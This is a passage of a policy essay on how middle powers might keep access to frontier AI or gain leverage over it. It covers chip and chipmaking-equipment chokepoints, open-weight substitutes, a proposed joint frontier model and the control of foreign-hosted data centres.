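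Anton Leicht, a researcher who writes about middle powers and AI, argues in *The Moonshot* (2026) that these countries had little influence because the administration was responding to a domestic security worry, used export controls as the quickest tool, and never seriously considered the effect on allies. If he is right, a threat to withhold chips could not have deterred the order, because officials would not have considered it. The threat might still have helped restore access, but the cut-off lasted less than three weeks, and the Korean members of Glasswing had not yet started using Mythos. Samsung and SK hynix would probably have lost far more by stopping their memory sales than they did from the cut-off. Features and Targets' *Challenges to Chokepoints* argues that nobody has empirically tested how far middle powers can use chokepoints against a leading power, and the events of June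 2026 provided little new evidence.

An ally's access may have contributed to the order. According to Financial News' *Did the U.S. government’s export restrictions on Anthropic’s model* (2026), the Washington Post reported that US officials had considered export controls after finding that Anthropic had given more organisations early access to Mythos than the officials had approved. Their questions about this access concerned a South Korean telecom company.

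### Carnegie's four scenarios

The Carnegie paper *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) offers a way to work out how much being cut off from frontier models would hurt a country. It sorts possible futures by how fast frontier AI improves and by the frontier premium, which is the gap in usefulness between the best models and the open or cheap alternatives.

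| Scenario | Progress at the frontier | Frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large |
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that nobody else can easily copy. The developers learn to prevent distillation, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. It then has the means and a strong motive to keep the best systems to itself, especially once they have serious military uses. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors advise middle powers to find a way to make the United States depend on them, such as a position in the supply chain, so that it would be reluctant to cut them off.

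In the other scenarios, the two variables largely determine what a government should do. In Tiered Access, the best models are much better than the alternatives but progress is slow, so a country has time to negotiate for a higher tier and build something to offer in return. In Transform or Die, powerful AI is cheap and widely available, and the main danger is that a country's companies, schools and armed forces adapt too slowly. In Adopt for Advantage, a middle power can treat AI much like earlier technologies and focus on using it better than its competitors. Spending heavily on a national frontier model would make little sense there, because a cheap alternative would do almost as well.

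Winter-Levy and his co-authors think that leverage at a chokepoint is useful in almost every scenario, and most useful in those where middle powers have the most to lose. They also recommend keeping options open until it is clearer which future is coming. But a middle power could follow all of this advice and keep its access to frontier models without making dominance by one state or company any less likely.

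The frontier premium matters in negotiations because it determines how much a country would lose if talks failed and it had to use its outside option. Suppose a country gains 100 a year from American frontier models and would gain 80 from free alternatives. The American government could extract concessions worth at most 20 a year by threatening to cut off access. If the country would also have to spend 10 a year on extra chips to run the alternatives, the limit rises to 30. A better outside option therefore makes a country harder to pressure, even if the country never uses it.

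### Open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. That lag matters more when the frontier is advancing faster. Suppose we measure models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and that this length doubles every T months at the frontier. A model L months behind can then complete tasks 2^(−L/T) times as long as the leader's. With a four-month lag, its tasks are 79 per cent as long as the leader's if the length doubles every year, 50 per cent if it doubles every four months, and 6 per cent if it doubles every month. A country could therefore move from Adopt for Advantage into Chokepoint World even if the lag stayed at four months.

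The lag is also larger if the best model isn't publicly available. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for months, so a comparison of public models would have left it out.

Frontier models can be no better than other models at routine security checks and much better at the hardest ones. When Anthropic tested the technique in Amazon's report, Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could write the one piece of exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in showing that Fable had done nothing special, but it still maintains that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

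Open-weight models are the safest of the substitutes because no government can take back a model that users elsewhere have already downloaded. But a downloaded model doesn't improve, so a country that wants to stay only four months behind the frontier needs a steady supply of new ones. Chinese companies publish a large share of the best open-weight models, and they could stop if selling access became more profitable or if the Chinese government told them to.

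The supply of open-weight models may also depend on access to American models. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers distil its models by sending them huge numbers of questions. If distillation is an important reason why open-weight models keep up, a long cut-off of foreign users could leave open-weight models further behind, as well as deny those users the American models.

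Running these models requires many chips. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so holding the model takes at least 13 of them, and in practice an operator would probably use two servers with eight chips each. A ministry can afford that, but serving a whole economy would take far more. If 16 chips could serve 1,000 people at once (an invented figure), serving a million at once would take 16,000 chips, equal to two thirds of the processors in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. AI systems that work unattended all day would need many more.

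Most of these chips would come from Nvidia, so the US government could restrict them as well as access to frontier models. Chips already installed would keep working, though. A country that already owns chips and has tested an open-weight model on its most important services can get through a cut-off much better than one that starts looking for chips after access is cut off.

### Turning to Chinese suppliers

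A government could also threaten to buy from Chinese companies instead. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that middle powers should exploit the rivalry between the US and China by credibly threatening to switch technologies, and that both would then offer better terms. The essay is about a bloc of countries that could switch to open-weight models or European chip designs, but the same logic applies to buying from Chinese companies.

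The threat works only if American officials believe that the country would be better off switching. Suppose the American offer is worth 60 to the country and the Chinese offer 70, but switching would lose it trade and military cooperation with the United States worth 30. Switching is then worth 40, so American officials can ignore the threat. If those losses were worth only 5, switching would be worth 65, and they would have to improve their offer.

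Japan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defence, so they would have a great deal to lose by turning to Chinese models. The leaders of the G7 spent much of their lunch at Evian discussing how to keep China from winning the AI race, POLITICO reported, and their governments would struggle to make a credible threat to buy from China soon afterwards. Kenya or Brazil would have less to lose. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) reports that African developers choose between models on practical grounds such as price and access, so they could switch to Chinese models without any government making a threat. But most African countries supply little that American developers need, so losing one of them as a customer would do the United States very little harm.

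China would also need enough compute to serve its new customers, and its own companies already want the little it has. A country could avoid this problem by running Chinese open-weight models on its own chips, but if those chips were American, the US government could respond by refusing to license more exports.

A country that switched to Chinese models would depend on Beijing, which can cut off access much as Washington did. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* warns that a special relationship with either superpower invites coercion. Using both suppliers, so that either could replace the other, is safer than switching, but it costs more and may not satisfy American officials worried about security. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve this kind of choice by working together, even though none can match American or Chinese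 AI alone.

Forethought recommends nearly the opposite strategy to liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea. The United States may need their help to stay ahead of China, so they should provide it and insist on continued access to frontier AI and new military technology in return. Forethought acknowledges that securing this access is hard, because it isn't clear what Britain could do if the Americans took the help and then denied it access. A government can't easily combine the two strategies, since preparing to buy from China would make the United States trust it less.

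If many countries did turn to China, the United States would be less likely to dominate the world alone. But most of the gain would go to China, and the countries that switched would have no more control over frontier models than before.

### A jointly built frontier model

Middle powers could instead try to build their own frontier model. Leicht bases the case for this on the premises that the best systems will give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the United States is too volatile for even its closest allies to rely on. Anyone who accepts both should conclude that a country needs its own frontier AI, however expensive, and he calls anything less "sovereignty theatre". People who reject the conclusion dispute one of the premises. Leicht has usually done so himself, but after the loss of Fable he thought the evidence for both was growing.

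In the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, he puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years for a group of allied democracies. That includes some 3 million Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. He expects governments to pay, because middle powers' capital markets are too shallow. He thinks the European Union, Canada and Australia are the most likely to join quickly. On Davidson's figures, they produce 18.5 per cent of world output, or roughly $22 trillion if the world produces $120 trillion. The project would cost about 0.6 per cent of their combined output each year. Governments spend more than this on many things, but this project might fail.

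The chips look harder to get than the money. A Blackwell chip has a little over twice the peak speed of an H100, so 3 million of them would equal about 7 million H100s, or two fifths of Stanford's estimate of world capacity. If capacity kept growing as fast as it has since 2022, the same chips would make up only about 4 per cent of the total two years later. The coalition would have to keep buying chips to maintain its share, and nearly every purchase would need at least the tacit consent of the US government.

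The coalition's engineers would also want the best coding agents (AI systems that write and test software), which are American. The US government could withdraw them mid-project, as it did with Fable, while engineers at American companies kept access. The coalition would therefore depend on American goodwill for tools it needed to become independent. To guard against losing access, it could buy chips early and use the strongest open-weight coding models, or threaten to withhold the Dutch machines that chipmakers need.

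Leicht acknowledges other difficulties. He notes that even rich companies struggle when they are slightly behind, citing xAI, which now rents computing capacity to Anthropic, and Meta, whose AI laboratory is in turmoil. The United States could put pressure on the coalition through trade or security, or offer one member a better deal to leave. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, so the project might lack two of the countries that matter most for chips. He writes that readers can take his essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the plan is absurd. He still thinks that bargaining for access to American AI is the best option, but that it won't work in every scenario. In the interview he argues more firmly that middle powers should band together and build.

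The European Council on Foreign Relations would prefer middle powers to pool their research on alternatives to today's AI methods, such as systems that learn to act in the physical world. The coalition would be betting that today's methods are about to run into limits, in which case it could catch up without matching American spending. Leicht rejects this because he thinks such research would produce its first results only after American companies had deployed superintelligence. In his view, a coalition has to compete with methods that are known to work. He is probably right if progress is fast. If progress is slow, the research would have time to produce results, but a country would also have less need of a frontier model.

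Supporters of joint projects often mention Airbus, the aircraft maker that European countries formed because none of them could compete with American manufacturers on its own. Airbus shows that such cooperation can work, but also that it can be slow. It began in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. Airbus could sell good aircraft to airlines while it caught up, but an AI model released a few years late would no longer be a frontier model.

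If the project succeeded, it would do more to prevent concentration than any other substitute, because it would create a frontier developer outside the United States and China. It looks unlikely to succeed, particularly without Japan and South Korea. Even a serious start might persuade American officials to offer the members better access to frontier models, but they could just as easily respond by blocking chip exports.

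### Whether a model some months behind helps

Unless a joint project succeeds, a country that loses access to American models will probably be using models some months behind the best. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* implies that these models would eventually be of little use, because once AI does most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, and its lead can only grow until it is decisive.

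That argument assumes that followers can't copy fast enough to make up for the leader's better research, and Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about whether they can. If good AI speeds up copying as much as they both expect, a slightly older model is very valuable because it helps a country stay close to the leader. If improvement eventually levels off, as Ord expects, a follower could reach the leader's level a few months later, provided the leader had not used those months to make its dominance permanent.

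Cybersecurity is the field where a short lag could already do damage, since an attacker with a newer model may find flaws that a defender's older model misses. But according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*, Anthropic thinks the bottleneck is now disclosing, verifying and patching flaws, rather than finding them. A hospital with an old model and staff who install patches promptly may be safer than one with Mythos and nobody to act on what it finds. Countries can also benefit from sharing what they discover, because they run much of the same software. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) concludes that middle powers were stronger in earlier cyber crises when they worked together.

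For most ordinary work, being a few months behind the frontier makes little difference. Tax offices and factories take years to reorganise around a new technology, and a model that was the best in the world last winter can still translate documents or check invoices. A government with such a model ready to run on its own chips need not give in to a threat to stop its public services overnight. This preparation costs a tiny fraction of $500 billion and is useful in all four of Carnegie's scenarios. In Chokepoint World, though, it would only keep public services running. To influence how the leader used its far better systems, the country would need to control something the leader couldn't do without.

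## Chips and the machines that make them

AI chips are the clearest example of something the leader couldn't do without. American companies design most of them but rely on suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The leverage of those four countries depends on how quickly a stoppage would hurt American developers and how long the United States would take to replace the supplier.

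### From quartz to a finished accelerator

An AI chip begins as quartz, a common mineral that smelters turn into silicon metal. China's share of silicon metal is 87 per cent, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), a preprint that measures how concentrated each step of the supply chain is. Other companies purify the silicon and slice it into thin wafers. China relies on other countries for this step, since Germany and South Korea purify about 69 per cent of its silicon, according to *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026). Chipmakers also use small amounts of refined metals. China produces 99 per cent of the world's gallium and 79 per cent of its tungsten.

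A lithography machine then projects the pattern of a circuit onto the wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Its suppliers include two German companies, Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers, according to Digi24's *Europa, în fața unui nou conflict comercial cu SUA*. Japanese companies make much of the light-sensitive coating that goes on the wafer, and Japan's Tokyo Electron is one of the largest sellers of other chipmaking equipment.

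Chips are made in factories called fabs. Taiwan's fabs have 92 per cent of the business of making the most advanced processors, and nearly all of that belongs to TSMC. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, make most of the HBM, and the American company Micron makes the rest. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a step called advanced packaging, and has about 90 per cent of that market. The finished product is called an accelerator. Nvidia designs 86 per cent of accelerators, using mostly American software.

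### How concentrated each step is

The HHI makes these steps easier to compare. In the HBM market, the largest supplier has about 57 per cent. If the other two have 22 and 21 per cent, the index is 57² + 22² + 21² = 4,174, the value Akimitsu reports. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives 2.4, so the market is about as concentrated as one split equally between two or three companies. American antitrust agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

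| Market, July 2026 | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (three companies) | 1,410 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three companies) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 |

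Akimitsu concludes that the public debate about AI monopolies concerns the least concentrated part of the industry. The ranking is probably right, but the two lowest figures are less reliable than they look. The figure for model usage comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to models from many companies, so it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. Chinese models received about 66 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic in July 2026, which suggests that its customers aren't typical. The cloud figure is based on revenue from all cloud services, not just AI. When Akimitsu groups frontier models (broadly defined) by the developer's country instead of by company, the index is about 5,500.

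The high figures depend on defining each market narrowly, as a single step that buyers can't avoid. That is reasonable for EUV lithography, but it guarantees a score of 10,000 because ASML is the only seller. The mineral figures use countries' market shares, while the chip figures use companies' shares. Counted by country, the HBM market would score about 6,600 instead of 4,174, because two of its three companies are South Korean. The country-based score measures leverage better, because one government could stop both companies from exporting.

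An HHI doesn't measure how long it would take to replace a supplier. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that power at a chokepoint also depends on stockpiles, the cost of switching, and the time needed to build new capacity and approve its output. Gallium and EUV machines have almost the same score, but gallium suppliers could be replaced much sooner. Gallium is a by-product of refining alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina and recover almost none of the gallium in it, so they could start by adding equipment to existing plants. No company other than ASML has a plant that could start making EUV machines.

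A high score also doesn't measure what the dominant supplier needs from others. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that no country or company in the chain is self-sufficient, since American designers need Asian fabs, and the fabs need foreign machines and materials.

### China's hold on minerals

China, itself a frontier country, holds most of the mineral chokepoints and has already used them. In 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, and in 2024 it banned their export to the United States. China can therefore use mineral supply to put pressure on the United States, the other leading state, and on every middle power that makes chips or chipmaking equipment.

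Geology explains little of this. China has 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves but processes 93 per cent of the world's graphite. It also refines 79 per cent of the cobalt, with barely 1 per cent of cobalt reserves. Brazil has about a quarter of the reserves of both graphite and rare earths and produces almost none of either. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all made gallium until cheaper Chinese supplies drove them out of the market. A new refinery would face the same competition, so Akimitsu recommends guaranteed purchases or a minimum price.

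Brazil, Australia and Kazakhstan could weaken China's position by refining more. They wouldn't gain much leverage, because no country holds a chokepoint once several refine gallium, but total coercive power in the market would fall. This would take time, because building a mine at a known deposit takes four to five years, and getting from discovery to production usually takes more than a decade.

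### Why lost supply matters more than a higher price

Gallium makes up far less than 1 per cent of the cost of a chip. Akimitsu argues that the danger in such markets is the loss of the input rather than a higher price. If an input accounts for 1 per cent of a product's cost and its price triples, the product costs only 2 per cent more to make. If the input disappears, the maker can't produce the product at all.

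By the same arithmetic, threatening to withhold a cheap input can be powerful, because the supplier gives up only $1 in sales for every $100 of production it stops. But the buyer can also protect itself cheaply by stockpiling. Two years' supply would cost about 2 per cent of one year's production costs, plus storage, although some chip chemicals spoil and can't be stockpiled this way.

HBM and fabrication make up a much larger part of an accelerator's cost, so SK hynix or TSMC could also hurt customers by raising prices. That would move profits from California to South Korea or Taiwan, but American companies would keep building data centres. To change what those companies or their government do about AI, a supplier would have to be willing to stop deliveries, or at least convince people that it was.

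### How a stoppage would unfold

Withholding chips slows the growth of AI without taking away the AI that already exists. The US government cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models within hours, but TSMC has no comparable way to switch off a processor it sold last year.

When growth is fast, though, a delay leaves developers with far less compute than they expected. World computing capacity has been growing by a factor of 3.3 a year. If no new chips arrived, capacity would stay roughly flat, and developers would have 30 per cent of the compute they had expected after one year and only 9 per cent after two.

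The effect of a cutoff depends just as much on who else loses the chips. The United States has about 72 per cent of recent AI compute. If chipmakers cut off only the United States and sold the whole year's output to other countries, its share would fall to 72 / 330, or 22 per cent. This is unrealistic, because Nvidia and other American companies own most of the designs, and the other countries don't have enough data centres to house the chips. A real stoppage would probably affect almost everybody. The American share would then stay near 72 per cent, and China, which makes some of its own chips, would be the country most likely to gain. Taiwan could do enormous harm to American developers this way, but that alone would not narrow their lead over developers in Europe or Japan.

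The delay also depends on which supplier acts. If TSMC stopped work, deliveries of new accelerators would stop within months. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC would keep making chips with those it has, and customers would notice only when new fabs failed to open. ASML could have a faster effect by refusing to service machines it has already sold. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that Chinese fabs would produce fewer usable chips within 12 to 18 months if ASML stopped maintaining their older machines. Those fabs have already stockpiled enough new machines for three years of expansion, so a ban on sales alone would affect them much less.

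How long replacement takes depends heavily on who attempts it. Despite its experience, TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona fab to volume production. *The Compute Bloc*, which Gretzinger labels speculative, estimates that a country starting from nothing would need a decade and would still have to buy its lithography machines from ASML. The United States has a head start in memory because Micron already makes HBM, but Micron would have to expand production nearly fivefold to replace both South Korean companies. Nobody has a credible estimate of when a second company could make EUV machines.

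These delays are long by the standards of AI, so the leverage looks strong, but past attempts to use chip supplies as leverage are less encouraging.

### Dutch machines and American pressure

In 2019 ASML was about to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer for the first time. The Dutch government blocked the sale at the last minute under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). American law gave the US government no direct way to stop the sale, because too little of the machine was American. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the newsletter Amuse on X, US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and the machine never shipped.

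Chinese fabs turned to machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, an older technology. In 2023 the Dutch government began to require licences for the better DUV models. That October the US government also restricted two older ones, the 1970i and the 1980i, citing their American parts. Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty. A year later the Dutch government extended its rules to the same machines and adopted the American wording, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reported. ASML then had to apply for these licences in The Hague instead of Washington, but the restrictions on what it could sell were much the same.

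So the Netherlands yielded each time, even though it has the most complete monopoly in the chain. This is partly because ASML's machines contain American parts. The parts let the US government claim authority over machines built in Veldhoven, and it could cut off their supply if the Dutch government ever withheld machines from American customers. ASML couldn't easily replace those parts, and the United States couldn't replace ASML, so each could seriously harm the other. But the Netherlands also depends on the United States for its defence, which makes it the weaker party in almost any dispute between them.

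The Dutch government is now resisting more firmly. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in April 2026, would require allies to match American restrictions within 150 days in the Senate version, or 240 in the House version. If they refused, the US government would apply its own rules to their companies. The bill would also stop ASML from maintaining the machines it has already sold to restricted Chinese fabs. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the bill as a violation of its sovereignty, and the European Union objected too. Digi24 reports that the White House told European officials the bill was Congress's idea. In early December, Congress was still deciding whether to attach it to the annual defence bill.

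China has been slow to find substitutes, and they are only partial. SMIC, its largest chipmaker, now makes AI processors for Huawei by exposing each wafer several times on DUV machines, which gives finer patterns than the machines were built for. About 40 per cent of the chips are usable, against the usual 80, so SMIC must process twice as many wafers for the same output, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. One analyst quoted in the article thinks that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with these tools. Chinese toolmakers have raised their share of the domestic market from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, but they are still weak in lithography. China had imported 343 DUV machines from ASML by the start of 2026 and can build only about five a year itself, according to VietTimes' *Mỹ chuẩn bị tung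 “đòn chí mạng*.

Seven years after the blocked sale, China still has no supply of EUV machines, but it has usable AI chips. A chokepoint held for that long can delay a very determined country by several years, which is encouraging for middle powers that want to slow a leader down. The Dutch case gives them much less reason to think they can decide for themselves when to use a chokepoint.

### Japanese chemicals and Nexperia's chips

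In July 2019, during a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, Japan began requiring a licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korean chipmakers depended heavily on Japanese suppliers for all three. Liu treats the episode as a warning, because South Korea responded by building up its own industry.

One of the chemicals, very pure hydrogen fluoride, was fairly easy to replace, and by January 2020 the South Korean company Soulbrain could make it in quantity. The light-sensitive coating for EUV lithography was harder to replace, but Japan kept approving shipments, and the chipmakers never had to stop production. South Korea did not give in. Japan lifted the curbs in March 2023, after a new South Korean president offered to compensate the victims from a domestic fund. He wanted better relations with Japan in general, so it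 is hard to attribute his offer to the curbs. Japanese companies lost some business because of the curbs, and South Korean companies learned to look for other suppliers.

The threat to withhold supplies had much more effect in the dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars. The Chinese company Wingtech has owned it since 2018. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia on national security grounds. In October China blocked exports from Nexperia's plant in China, and within weeks Honda had to halt production of some cars, while Mercedes-Benz searched for alternatives. According to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*, China lifted the ban after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in late October, and in November the Dutch government gave up control as a "show of goodwill".

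The Dutch government yielded in about two months to a country that withheld parts worth a tiny fraction of the price of a car. The carmakers held small stocks and couldn't quickly test and approve parts from other companies. The Netherlands also took no part in the decisive meeting, which was between the two frontier countries.

But China's victory was incomplete. An Amsterdam court had suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and in February 2026 it upheld the suspension and ordered an investigation. In November it placed new restrictions on Wingtech's dealings with the company (Yicai Global, 2026, *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*). Nexperia's Dutch and Chinese halves were also separating. The Dutch headquarters had interrupted wafer shipments to the Chinese plant, and it now accuses Wingtech of building a rival supply chain in China. Nexperia is suing Wingtech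 and three others for $2 billion (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). If the accusation is true, a substitute for the Dutch wafers appeared within about a year.

The three cases don't show that the most sophisticated product gives the most leverage. China got its way with simple parts because its customers were unprepared and it actually stopped deliveries. Japan had more advanced products but kept supplying them. The Nexperia dispute is the more relevant precedent for Taiwan or South Korea, since AI companies compete for every accelerator they can get and can't have large stocks of spares. But China won that dispute, and it could withstand retaliation far better than Taiwan or South Korea could.

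### Rebuilding the supply chain in the United States

One objection is that chip suppliers have leverage only until the United States can manage without them. It has been working on this since 2020, when TSMC announced a $12 billion site in Phoenix, Arizona. The plan has since grown to $265 billion and 12 facilities, ten of them fabs. The first fab began volume production in late 2024. IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* notes that two administrations have supported the project, including with up to $6.6 billion in grants under President Biden.

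TSMC's Arizona site now makes chips in large numbers. At a ceremony in Phoenix in December 2026, AMD's chief executive said the company had shipped millions of its best server processors made there. Apple expected the site to make more than 100 million chips for it in 2026. But nearly all of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips, its newest generation, still came from Taiwan, according to UA.News' *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*. The first Arizona fab makes 4-nanometre chips, which are two generations older.

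The next steps will take years. The second fab is expected to begin mass production in the third quarter of 2027 (Hindustan Times, *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*). The third is due to receive its first machines in September 2027 (Chen, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, 2026). Approving the production lines and raising output can then take up to another year (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, 2025), so the third fab is unlikely to matter much before late 2028.

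Packaging is the tighter constraint. TSMC plans to open an advanced packaging plant in Arizona by 2029 (Brown, 2026, *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap*). Until American packaging capacity catches up, many AI processors made in Arizona will have to be shipped across the Pacific for packaging. TSMC is also still adding capacity in Taiwan, where it is building one of the world's largest packaging bases in the city of Taibao (Qin and Yang, 2026, *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan*).

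Even after TSMC completes its announced fabs in Arizona, the United States would lose much of its supply of AI chips if production in Taiwan stopped. According to City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips is expected to be in Arizona by then. American buyers took 78 per cent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. If they still wanted 78 of every 100 units when Taiwanese production stopped, and received all 30 that Arizona made, they would lose about 60 per cent of their normal supply. That would be extremely painful, but a government could plan around it, whereas it could hardly plan around losing nearly everything.

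Taiwan's leverage should therefore last at least until the end of the decade, but it will probably shrink each year from about 2028. The other suppliers will keep theirs longer. The Arizona fabs need ASML's machines and Japanese materials, and their processors need memory that comes mostly from South Korea. A second source reduces dependence only at the step where it is added. Building new fabs in the United States may even make ASML more important, since each one has to be equipped and maintained.

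Taiwan also helped bring this about. Trump has accused the island of stealing the American chip business, which its government denies, and has pressed it to move production. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits the latest $100 billion to a trade and investment deal with Taiwan announced in January 2026. TSMC also had its own reasons, including customers' requests for more American capacity. Still, Taiwan's hold on advanced chips did not protect it from pressure to give up part of it.

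### What chip suppliers could prevent

A supplier whose leverage is shrinking has a reason to trade it soon for something that lasts, such as guaranteed access to frontier models. Taiwan and South Korea could try this over the next few years, but Britain and Canada can't quickly acquire a comparable position. Winter-Levy and his co-authors trace Taiwan's position to investments in the early 1980s, four decades before the current demand for AI chips.

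Guaranteed access would protect only the supplier. To stop the United States from dominating everyone else, suppliers would have to make deliveries depend on how American developers and officials use their AI, and none has publicly tried to. A threat by Taiwan to halt all chip production would also be hard to believe, because its economy relies on chip exports and it depends on the United States for its security.

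TSMC may do more to prevent dominance by a single company, and it can do so without threatening anyone. It can't make enough wafers for all its customers, so it has to decide who gets them. "I don't have any more wafers to share with you," its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told customers at the December ceremony. TSMC has a commercial interest in keeping several large customers, because a single buyer could dictate its prices. By supplying AMD and Broadcom as well as Nvidia, it keeps alternatives to Nvidia's chips on the market. This does less to spread power among the companies that own the data centres, because the same few companies buy most of the chips, whoever designs them.

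Chip suppliers can do least about a small group that takes over the American government. Such a group would already control the installed chips, which could run AI systems for the police and the civil service for years. Foreign suppliers could stop the group from getting more chips, but the more fabs the United States has at home, the less that threat would deter it.

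## Hosting data centres and supplying electricity

Hosting data centres gives a country faster leverage than making chips does, because a host can cut the power to processors already in use. But hosts are easier to replace than chipmakers, since many countries can offer land and electricity. A host also usually controls only part of what happens inside the data centre.

### Who controls the data centre at Narvik

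Control over a data centre has four parts: the land and power, ownership of the chips, operation of the software, and the law that governs the operator. At a campus near Narvik, in northern Norway, these parts are divided among three countries.

| Kind of control | Who holds it at Narvik | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Norwegian authorities, power suppliers and the grid operator, Statnett | Norway |
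| Ownership of the chips | Nscale, a cloud company whose largest shareholder is the Norwegian group Aker | Britain, partly Norway |
| Operation of the software | Microsoft, from 2027 | United States |
| Law governing the operator | American law, plus Norwegian law for what happens on site | United States and Norway |

Microsoft will rent more than 30,000 Nvidia Rubin chips in Narvik, Norway, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, and OpenAI says it will get computing power in Norway through Microsoft. Nscale and Nordkraft, a regional energy group, manage the data centre buildings together, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*.

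If Norway fell out with Microsoft or the US government, most of its lawful options would be slow. It could raise taxes, inspect the site or refuse permission to expand. Refusing expansion would hurt because Nscale wants much more Norwegian power. It has applied for up to a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power station, at Hemnes, farther south. The queue for grid connections there is already so full that another applicant would have to drop out before Nscale could connect (Valle (2026), in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland*). Norway's Security Act also lets the government block business activity that threatens national security. In 2021 the government used it to stop the sale of the engine maker Bergen Engines to a Russian-controlled company.

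Norway could cut the electricity, and the machines would stop once their backup power ran out. Norwegian law allows electricity rationing in an emergency, but a dispute over access to an AI model would hardly count as one. Norway could also expropriate the chips if it paid full compensation. It would then own one of the largest public clusters in Europe, but without Microsoft's software or OpenAI's models, and probably without any way to buy replacement chips. A government would do this only in an extreme crisis.

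American law affects the Narvik data centre because Microsoft leases its chips. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can require an American provider to hand over data it controls, even if the data are stored abroad. In 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee French data would never be handed over without French consent. The US government could also order Microsoft to stop serving a country's customers, much as it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026. The main advantage of having a European owner is that Nscale would still own the chips, and could rent them to someone else or run open-weight models on them once Microsoft's lease ended.

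### Why American companies build abroad

The grid is the main reason. New data centres in northern Virginia, the traditional centre of the American industry, wait up to seven years for a connection, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Companies can avoid the wait by generating electricity on site with gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. Much of the world is no faster. Connections take up to seven years in Germany and up to ten in the Netherlands, although Malaysia connects new data centres in under three years.

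Americans have also turned against data centres. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new ones, and some members of Congress want a national moratorium. Days after the midterm elections of November 2026, OpenAI promised in a "community compact" to change how it builds them (Combs (2026), in *OpenAI announces data centre community compact after political earthquake*). A company that can also build in Norway or Abu Dhabi depends less on American voters. Some foreign customers also need computing nearby, because their laws keep certain data in the country or because their robots need faster responses than a data centre on another continent can provide.

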